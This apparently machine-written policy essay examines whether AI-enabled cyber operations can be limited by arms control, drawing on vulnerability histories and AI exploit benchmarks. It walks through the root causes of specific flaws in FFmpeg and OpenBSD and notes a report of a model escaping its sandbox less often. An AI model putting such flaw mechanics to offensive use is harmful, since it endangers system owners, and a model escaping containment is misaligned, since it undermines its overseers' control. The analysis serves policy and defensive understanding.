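# Why AI-Enabled Cyber Operations Are Hard to Restrict by Agreement

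## Background: software vulnerabilities, cyber operations and arms control

A cyber operation is unauthorised entry into a computer system, or interference with one, for spying, theft, disruption or damage. It is AI-enabled when an AI model does part of the work, such as finding a way in or writing the program that the intruder runs once inside. States and criminals already use models for this. A common argument is that governments can do little to restrict such operations by international agreement, because models that can write and repair software can also attack it. To judge that argument, readers need to know how software flaws arise and disappear, what intruders use them for, and what past arms control agreements have limited.

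### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is code, or a sequence of inputs, that uses the flaw. Most vulnerabilities are ordinary programming mistakes. A vulnerability called Copy Fail, which became public in 2026, had a fairly typical history.

Developers accidentally introduced the Copy Fail vulnerability into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on which most servers run, in 2017, when they changed a cryptographic component to make it faster. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), anyone with an ordinary account could alter four bytes in the computer's in-memory copy of a file, and could gain full control by picking the right file. The file on disk stayed the same, so software that checks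 files there for tampering would not detect the change.

The flaw then sat in the code for about nine years, which is long but not extraordinary. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a study of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, put the typical time before disclosure at 218 weeks, or a little over four years, though its method probably overstates the figure. A vulnerability is called a zero-day as long as the people who maintain the program do not know about it. During that time no patch exists, and an attacker who finds the vulnerability first can use it against every copy of the program that contains it.

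Methods for finding vulnerabilities include reading the code and fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing has trouble finding mistakes like Copy Fail, where the program keeps running but does the wrong thing. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found Copy Fail while studying the kernel's cryptographic code with an AI tool that analyses source code.

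Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and the developers committed a fix on 1 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). Copy Fail was strictly no longer a zero-day once the maintainers knew of it, but the public did not know, and there was nothing to install for nine days. Anyone who obtains a report at this stage, possibly a government, has a head start on everyone else. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US Department of Homeland Security set up to study major incidents, examined a 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. Its *CSRB Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary* found that the Chinese government could use its reporting rules to learn of new vulnerabilities early and exploit them.

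The fix of 1 April also created a risk that attackers would learn of the flaw before most users were protected. Linux developers work in public, so anyone who read the change and understood what it repaired could have worked out the flaw. Most users get the kernel through a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, whose maintainers must test the fix and send it out. Theori disclosed the flaw four weeks later, on 29 April, together with a working exploit of 732 bytes. UCLA's security office noted reports of attacks the next day.

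Some Linux distributions had no patch ready when the Copy Fail vulnerability was disclosed. On 30 April, Ubuntu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) announced a stopgap that switched off the faulty component, and Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) gives 3 May as the start of the hurried release cycle for the repaired kernel. These notices contradict CyberScoop's *'Copy Fail' is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*, which reported that the major distributions had issued patches before the disclosure. In a message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), a person who helps handle advance notices for distributions asked the kernel team for a direct warning in such cases, about a week before disclosure and never more than fourteen days.

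After disclosure, a vulnerability is called an N-day. It is publicly known but not yet patched everywhere, so attackers no longer need to discover it themselves. CyberScoop reported that within five days, hundreds of further exploits for Copy Fail were in circulation, most of them copies of the original with cosmetic changes or in another programming language. The flaw's one large limitation was that attackers already needed some access to the machine, so they had to combine it with another way in.

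React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. According to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* by Davidson (2025), who found the flaw, he reported it on 29 November 2025. The patch and disclosure followed on 3 December, and the first real public exploit appeared about 30 hours later. Within days, Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reported that Amazon had confirmed attempts to exploit the flaw by groups with links to the Chinese state. JPCERT/CC, Japan's national response centre, handled a case in which several attackers broke into the same victim at nearly the same time (*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, 2026).

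Defenders move much more slowly. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the latest yearly study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, which covers November 2024 to October 2025. Across some 13,000 organisations, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38%. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, making this the most common way into a victim's network for the first time in the study's 19 years. AI does not explain that rise, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. Verizon blamed the slower patching on the number of new vulnerabilities.

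Sometimes there is no patch to install. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure. In the extreme case of Log4j, the Cyber Safety Review Board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*.

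### Kinds of cyber operation

Intruders can do very different things once inside a network, and governments react more to what they do than to how they got in. In testimony to Congress in March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, said that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal ransomware groups break into American networks to collect intelligence, create options for future disruption, and make money (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

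Espionage is the kind of cyber operation that states tolerate most. Nearly all states practise it, and international law has no general rule against spying in peacetime. A government that discovers a spy in its networks will usually remove the intruder and may complain or impose sanctions, but it generally accepts that states spy.

Theft and extortion are crimes in almost every legal system, and police and prosecutors deal with them. The typical case is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them and demand payment. Help Net Security reports that ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest study, although 69% of the victims did not pay. For North Korea, theft is also a tool of statecraft. Gabbard estimated that it probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, money that helps fund its strategic weapons.

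Disruption means stopping or damaging something, such as a power supply or a hospital's records. If the effects are serious enough, a government may regard the operation as a use of force and claim a right to respond with force.

Preparation for war is harder to recognise because it damages nothing. The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a group that the United States attributes to the Chinese state. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. It got in through routers, firewalls and similar equipment, often using public exploits for N-days and sometimes using its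 own zero-days. Once inside, it mostly used the administrators' own tools, and it did very little after stealing passwords.

That inactivity was part of the evidence of the group's purpose. The intruders renewed their access and studied how to reach the machines that control physical equipment, whereas spies copy documents. The agencies concluded "with high confidence" that the group was "pre-positioning" itself to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024) reports the US government's wider judgement that Chinese activity had shifted in recent years from espionage towards such preparation. The case also shows why the categories are hard to apply in practice. Access gained for one purpose can serve another, so the investigators had to infer the purpose from the choice of targets and years of behaviour.

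Calls for cyber arms control sometimes mix these categories. In 2015 the *New York Times* asked for limits on a cyber arms race. Rosenzweig (2015) objected in *Problems with Cyber Arms Control* that some of its examples, a bank theft and the break-in at Sony, were "a pretty long way from warfare".

### What a coding agent does

An agent is an AI model that runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. A coding agent has a programmer's tools. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, described the parts of a coding agent to a committee of the US Congress in June 2026. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) lists them as the model itself, the "harness" built around it, the environment in which the agent's commands run, and the external tools it can call.

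The model on its own only produces text. Suppose a user reports that a program fails on certain dates. The model writes a request to see the relevant files, and the harness, which is ordinary software, fetches them and adds their contents to the model's input. The model then writes a correction and a command to run the program's tests. The harness runs the command and returns the output, including any error messages. If a test fails, the model tries something else, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

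Given a different instruction, the agent can use the same cycle to search for vulnerabilities. It reads the code, finds a place where the programmer assumed something about the input, writes an input that violates the assumption, and runs the program to see what happens. Meserole told the committee that the leading agents, including those built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, can now identify new vulnerabilities on their own. He called this ability inherently dual-use, by which he meant that it benefits both attackers and defenders.

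Who can supervise an agent depends on where its model runs. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and end their access. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can do neither.

### What states can limit by agreement

Arms control means agreed limits between states on having, making or using a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sorts such agreements by the stage in a weapon's life at which they apply. Some restrict transfer, such as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which is meant to keep the underlying technology from spreading. The conventions on landmines and cluster munitions forbid states to produce or possess the weapons. The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow allowed possession but capped the numbers.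 Other agreements, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 on poison gas, restrict only use.

Governments also have milder instruments. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, which may or may not become part of a treaty. The modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, for example, build on an ancient aversion to poison in war. An export control is a national law on what firms may sell abroad. Governments can coordinate such laws without a treaty, as members of the Australia Group have done since 1985 for materials and equipment that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline between two capitals, makes misunderstanding less likely but does not limit any weapon.

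An agreement's legal form seems to matter less than one might expect. Countries have broken binding treaties in wartime, and CNAS points to cases in which the United States and the Soviet Union held back from a weapon without any written agreement. By this account, states keep their word mostly because they fear that their adversaries will respond in kind. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Checking that other parties are keeping an agreement is called verification, and it ranges from formal inspections to informal methods such as satellite photography.

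CNAS groups the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with the horror or instability it causes. Feasibility depends on whether states can clearly define what they are banning, comply in practice and verify compliance, and on how many states must take part.

### The argument

Doubts about cyber arms control predate capable coding agents. Rosenzweig, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, argued in 2015 that states could not sign a treaty on cyber weapons when nobody could define a cyber weapon. As he put it, "right now we know it when we see it", which means only after someone has used it. He also cited the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith's view that such treaties are inherently unverifiable. The AI version of the argument includes both objections, along with claims about the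 models.

Its premises do not form a single chain. The claims about what the models can do, and about how many people have them, support the claims about definition and checking: the more an attacker's tool resembles a programmer's, and the more people own one, the harder it is to write a ban or to police it. In CNAS's terms these are all matters of feasibility. The claim about what states want concerns desirability, and it could carry the conclusion almost alone, since a government that means to keep its cyber options has little reason to sign even a clear and checkable agreement. In full, the argument runs:

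1. Skill at writing code brings with it skill at finding vulnerabilities.
2. Nobody can separate the defensive use of that skill from the offensive use.
3. Many states, companies and criminals already have the ability and use it.
4. No workable definition marks off what an agreement would ban.
5. States cannot check one another's compliance at a cost that they would accept.
6. States prefer to keep the option of cyber operations for themselves.

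Therefore, international agreements to restrict AI-enabled cyber operations will either fail or leave cyber out.

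## Why models that write code well also find vulnerabilities

A coding agent searches for vulnerabilities the same way it repairs a program, in a cycle of reading, running and revising. Human researchers work in much the same way. Premise 1, that skill at writing code brings skill at finding vulnerabilities, is based on this overlap between the two tasks.

### The steps that programming and flaw-finding share

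Before changing a function that averages a list of numbers, a programmer reads it and the code that calls it. The function divides by how many numbers are in the list, so it works only if there is at least one; otherwise it divides by zero. A careful programmer therefore tests it with an empty list and sees the program stop with an error. If the cause is unclear, the programmer prints intermediate values or uses a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows what is in its memory.

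Someone looking for vulnerabilities takes the same steps and may find the same fault. Whether it is also a vulnerability depends on facts outside the function. If the list always comes from the program itself, the fault is a nuisance at most. It is a vulnerability if a stranger can crash a server by sending an empty list over the internet, because the owner does not allow strangers to do that. The search for vulnerabilities therefore involves ordinary debugging as well as judging who controls the input and what the failure would let that person do.

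A programmer usually stops when the tests pass, whereas someone looking for vulnerabilities keeps going until something fails. Continuing the search takes persistence more than a separate skill, and an agent can keep trying for as long as somebody pays for the computing.

Writing an exploit is further from everyday programming than finding a vulnerability is. The author has to keep a malfunctioning program running and make it behave in a chosen way, despite the defences built into browsers and operating systems. Few programmers need this skill. Much of the disagreement about what AI models can do comes from treating finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as one ability.

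### A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

Nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, a library that encodes and decodes it. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that there are papers on how to fuzz it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes a flaw in the library that Claude Mythos Preview found without human help after the initial prompt. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote the paper at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models.

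The flaw is in the code for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When the decoder smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighboring block, but it may use them only if both blocks belong to the same slice. To check this, FFmpeg keeps a table that records the slice number for every position in the frame.

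Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold values from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and can run into the billions. Before decoding starts, the program fills the whole table with 65,535 to mark each position as not yet owned by any slice. The code therefore relies on no real slice being numbered 65,535, but it does not enforce this.

Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so the assumption holds. In a frame with 65,536 slices, however, the last slice has the same number that the decoder uses to mark empty positions. When the decoder compares a block in that slice with an empty position beside it, the numbers match, so it treats the empty position as a real block. It then writes outside the memory set aside for the picture, and the program crashes.

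This reasoning requires no knowledge of hacking. A reviewer who cared only about correct video could notice that the counter can hold larger numbers than the table can, and ask what happens when the count exceeds the table's limit. The repair is also ordinary programming, such as limiting the counter. Fuzzers presumably missed the flaw because randomly generated files almost never contain so many valid slices in one frame.

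Developers introduced the marker in 2003, when they added the format to FFmpeg, and it became dangerous when they reorganised the code in 2010. Human reviewers missed the flaw too. Carlini and colleagues do not rate it as critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes, and they think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000 in total, also revealed other vulnerabilities, three of which the maintainers had fixed by April 2026.

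### Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The FFmpeg result came from a simple set-up. The testers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment without internet access, and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Mythos Preview as its model. They gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The agent then went through its usual cycle and either produced a bug report or answered that there was no bug.

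The testers gave each agent a different file so that hundreds of them wouldn't find the same flaw. Beforehand, the model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. Another agent then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

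Most of the published flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. AddressSanitizer, a standard programming tool, detects these errors as they happen, so the testers could use it to verify the model's reports. In earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6, a model about two months older, Anthropic reported 112 bugs to the makers of Firefox, and all of them were genuine.

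Carlini and colleagues report three sets of figures, the most quoted of which concerns exploits for Firefox. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control of the program 29 more times, whereas Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's document describing the model and its tests, gives the details behind the figure of 181. The test consisted of 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes, so the trials measured exploitation, not discovery. Nearly every success used the same two bugs. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and across both versions of the test it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a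 compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The jump from 2 to 181 is therefore a real improvement, but in how reliably the model exploits a few bugs when an important defence is missing.

The second set of figures covers discovery as well. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand of the project's repositories, and graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to an attacker fully controlling what the program executes next (tier 5). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once, and neither reached tier 5. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers, roughly twice as many as either of the other models, along with a handful at tiers 3 and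 4 and ten at tier 5, all on fully patched software.

The third result concerns how well the model judges severity. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic sends its contractors the bugs it considers most severe, so the sample is weaker evidence of how well the model rates minor ones.

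Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which they call "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Their account supports the premise that models that write code well also find vulnerabilities, but they also credit reasoning and autonomy, and outsiders cannot inspect the training to confirm the account.

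### Coding scores beside cyber scores

If coding skill brings cyber skill, models that score higher on one should usually score higher on the other. Anthropic has published enough figures in 2026 for a rough comparison of five models. SWE-bench Pro is a coding benchmark in which the model has to change code to solve real problems from actively maintained software projects. The other two columns show results from a later version of the OSS-Fuzz test and the Firefox test.

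| Model | SWE-bench Pro (tasks solved) | OSS-Fuzz (any crash) | Firefox (full exploit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | no figure | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | 76.7% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 38.5% or 61.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80% | 80% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 52.4% |

Most of the figures for the last three models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The coding scores for the first two come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on the forum of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Mythos 5 row uses the coding score of Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Opus 4.8 has two OSS-Fuzz scores because the Opus 5 system card gives 38.5% and the Mythos 5 card, as quoted by the research group Epoch AI, gives 61.5%. The OSS-Fuzz shares are far higher than in the April test because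 this version uses only about 830 entry points where a crash is known to be possible.

Models that are better at coding also tend to be better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Nine of the ten possible pairs among the five models rank in the same order on SWE-bench Pro and the Firefox test. In the remaining pair, Opus 5 scores slightly higher than Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro but exploits Firefox less often.

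This correlation cannot show that coding skill is the cause, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, for instance, scores also rose from 84.3% to 90.8% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, but skill at web research is unlikely to explain better exploits. More computing power or better training could raise all these scores at once. To isolate the effect of coding, a developer would have to compare models that differ only in their coding training. The sample is also small, with only five models, all made and tested by one company. Coding tests can also rank models differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below Opus 5 on SWE-bench Pro but above it on DeepSWE, a set of longer programming tasks.

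For the argument about agreements, why these abilities occur together matters less than whether they can be separated in practice. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are almost equal at coding and at provoking crashes in OSS-Fuzz, but they differ greatly at exploitation. Mythos 5 reached full control of the target on 13 OSS-Fuzz entry points and Opus 5 on 4, and the gap on Firefox is 36 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 is nearly as good at identifying vulnerabilities but clearly weaker at developing exploits. On these figures, a model that codes well can also find flaws, but its ability to exploit them can still vary widely.

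### Independent evaluations and newer models

Anthropic designed several of these tests itself, so results from outsiders carry extra weight. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a target to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

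The second exercise, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three months later, an early version of Opus 5 finished the exercise in eight of ten attempts, according to findings from the institute that Anthropic reprinted in the Opus 5 system card.

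These simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones because no defenders respond and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already access. By July 2026, no model had completed Doing Life, a harder simulation that adds anti-virus software and other basic protections, though Opus 5 got through 22 of its 23 steps.

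The network exercises are also weaker evidence for premise 1 than tests on source code. The simulated companies have outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, and exploiting these takes a system administrator's knowledge as much as a programmer's. That may be why the institute found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 about equally capable, although Anthropic's exploitation tests had found a difference between them.

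Models from another developer show the same rise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human guidance. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

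The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, using a suite of 226 challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Anthropic's later models continue the pattern. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists coding among the areas of improvement, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found the model better at discovering vulnerabilities.

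### Other explanations for the skill

Sceptics can accept all these results and still doubt that coding skill explains them, because the models might have learned security directly. Anthropic trains its models partly on public internet text, which includes decades of vulnerability reports and explanations of past attacks. Some evidence suggests that this material helps. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, it sometimes referred to published instructions.

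Carlini and colleagues tested the model on zero-days because it could not have memorised them. The model could still have borrowed its methods. They accept that the exploitation techniques were well known, and add that most human experts reuse known techniques too.

A model trained without any security texts would probably lose more of its skill at exploitation than at discovery. The FFmpeg flaw, for example, follows from the sizes of two integers, which any course on C programming covers. Removing every lesson about flaws from the training data while keeping good material on programming would also be difficult, because the public history of open-source projects contains many mistakes alongside their corrections. These are inferences, because the figures published with the models do not include a comparison with a model trained in this way.

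A company might also deliberately train a model on cyber tasks, and that model's results would then reveal little about the role of coding skill. Anthropic says it did not do this for Mythos Preview or Opus 5. *Path to Astra* contains no comparable statement, so Astra is better evidence of what models can do than of where the ability comes from. Opus 5 is more useful for testing the premise because it nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws without being deliberately trained to find them.

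The software around the model is another possible explanation. Anthropic's testers supplied the file ranking, the crash detector and the final check, and the OSS-Fuzz entry points exist because people had already prepared the programs for fuzzing. All of this raises the scores, but it does not explain why models differed on the Firefox test, where they all had the same set-up. A better set-up can still help a weaker model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May, only one model besides Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, on 2 of 41 flaws and using its developer's proprietary software. Most of the software in Anthropic's set-up was also standard for coding agents, so its contribution gives little reason to treat finding flaws as a separate skill from programming.

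A model can apparently write working software, and find flaws in other people's, without reliably writing secure code itself. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, has a benchmark that tests whether an agent can repair vulnerabilities in real code without breaking the program. Fable 5, working through Claude Code, scored 59.8% for code that worked but only 19.0% for code that was secure.

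### Finding, exploiting and the kinds of flaw

In tests that separate finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, the newest models improved most at exploiting them. In the ExploitBench trials, Cheng and colleagues found that every model could trigger the flaws it was given, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards an exploit. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past V8's internal barrier, and it achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of the intended flaws and Opus 4.6 for 15, with a limit of two hours per vulnerability and security defences switched off.

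A model's ability to find vulnerabilities is harder to assess than its ability to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and places Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. The best models had already exhausted the public benchmarks for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at real discoveries instead. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average.

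That increase coincided with a surge in spending. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than locating it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

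These cases weaken the claim that Mythos Preview was a breakthrough in discovery, but they strengthen premise 1. If earlier and smaller models could already find serious flaws, the ability arrived well before Mythos Preview and more models have it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves time for the people who check the reports.

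The choice of memory errors is a more serious limit on the evidence. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons for it: the most important software is written in languages prone to such errors, the easy ones were found long ago, their team knows the subject, and a tool can confirm each finding. That confirmation may make the models look more capable than they are, because an agent needs a clear signal of success to correct itself. Many vulnerabilities give no such signal. A website that shows one customer's records to another does not crash, and a program can recognise the mistake only if somebody has specified who may see what.

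There is also evidence, though less of it, that models can find flaws other than memory errors. Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that a researcher found with an AI tool in 2026, did not crash anything. Anthropic's testers also ran models on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. Flaws in these programs usually lie in the rules for payment. The testers chose 12 contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation. Here too, testers can easily measure success by checking whether the money moved.

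The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. A general-purpose model that can read unfamiliar code, run it and debug it will also find real vulnerabilities, even if its developer did not intend this, at least where it has the source code and some way to confirm a failure. None of the five Claude models is strong at coding but weak at finding flaws. Models have also become better at writing exploits as their coding has improved, but less evenly. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 leaves open the possibility that developers could limit a model's ability to write exploits without giving up much coding skill.

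## Whether defensive use can be separated from attack

Even if developers could weaken a model's exploit-writing without hurting its coding, they would still face premise 2, which holds that nobody can separate the defensive use of these skills from the offensive use. This often means that finding a flaw to repair it is the same work as finding one to break in. Sometimes it means the stronger claim that no company or government can give defenders a capable model and keep attackers from using it. There is good evidence for the first claim, but whether the second is true depends mostly on who holds the model.

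### One request from three people

Suppose three people give a coding agent the same program and the same instruction to find its security flaw. The program's maintainer wants to fix the flaw. A tester has been hired by a company that uses the program to try to break into its network. An intruder wants that company's customer records.

The request does not show whether the maintainer or the intruder sent it. Having the source code does not identify the maintainer if the program is open source, because anyone can get the code. The maintainer could add that the program is hers, but the intruder could make the same claim.

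The answer would also be the same. Anthropic's testers gave Claude Mythos Preview much the same instruction, and its bug reports, according to Carlini and colleagues, came with a sample exploit and steps to reproduce the failure. One report described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The flaw was in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol that makes sure data sent over the internet arrives complete. The sending computer numbers the bytes, and the receiving computer reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, the ranges it has sent but the other side has not acknowledged. When a report arrives, OpenBSD shrinks or deletes the gaps that the report covers, and it may add a new gap at the end of the list. It checked that the end of the reported range was plausible before making these changes, but it did not check the start.

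The missing check matters because of how OpenBSD compares byte numbers. These numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero after about four billion, so the program subtracts one from the other and uses the sign of the result to tell which comes first. This works as long as the two are less than 2^31 (about two billion) apart, as real ones always are. An attacker can send a start roughly 2^31 away from the real ones, which makes the subtraction overflow. The start is then treated as both below the gap and above the highest byte acknowledged so far. As a result, the program deletes the only gap on its list, then tries to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and the machine crashes.

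To repair this, the maintainer needs to know which check is missing, and she needs an input that causes the crash so that she can confirm the fault and test her fix. Sending that input is the entire attack, and anyone who can reach an OpenBSD machine over the network can do it, and repeat it whenever the machine restarts. The hired tester would send the same input, at a time agreed with her client. The maintainer, the attacker and the tester differ in whether the machine's owner gave permission and in what they do afterwards, and neither fact appears in the program or in the model's output.

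Other flaws can be repaired without an exploit. A maintainer can usually repair a memory error in a browser after seeing the crash, but an intruder also needs an exploit that uses the error to take control. Hired testers often need an exploit too, because clients want proof that a flaw is serious. Defence and attack therefore overlap almost completely in finding flaws, but only partly in exploiting them.

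Patches also help both attackers and defenders. As with Copy Fail, anyone who reads a public fix can try to work out the flaw it repairs. The natural repair for the OpenBSD flaw adds one comparison, which shows exactly which check was missing. Sellers of closed software publish only the compiled program, but attackers can still compare the versions from before and after a patch, though this takes more effort. Models reduce that effort. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could analyse closed-source programs and turn N-days into working exploits.

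AI companies do not dispute any of this. A report on managing cyber risk from their association, the Frontier Model Forum, makes the same point about finding flaws.

### Removing the skill from the model

A developer could try to build a model that lacks the dangerous skill by leaving security material out of the training data. Another method is unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge.

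Both methods work best on knowledge that other tasks rarely need, such as the recipe for a nerve agent. Knowledge of software flaws is different, because programmers need much of it to write safe code. Removing enough of it to stop a model from finding flaws would therefore probably also make the model worse at reviewing and repairing programs. Carlini and colleagues observed that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

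Even measuring programming and cyber ability separately is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming, among the cyber benchmarks that companies might use to judge a threat. A developer who treats a coding score as evidence of cyber ability cannot easily show that it has reduced a model's cyber ability while preserving its programming ability.

Exploit-writing is a more promising ability to remove, as the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 suggests. But that gap is weak evidence, because two models can differ for many reasons other than one having had an ability deliberately removed. Removing exploit-writing would also take away a tool needed by hired testers and by software owners who have hundreds of reported flaws and want to know which ones an attacker could actually use.

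Anthropic kept cyber skills in its strongest models and controls who can use those skills and for what. Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public, and Mythos 5, which it restricted, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

### Refusals and filters

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests. They can also add a filter, a separate program that reads exchanges between users and the model and stops those that resemble an attack. Because the maintainer's request looks like the intruder's, a filter strict enough to stop the intruder will also stop some maintainers.

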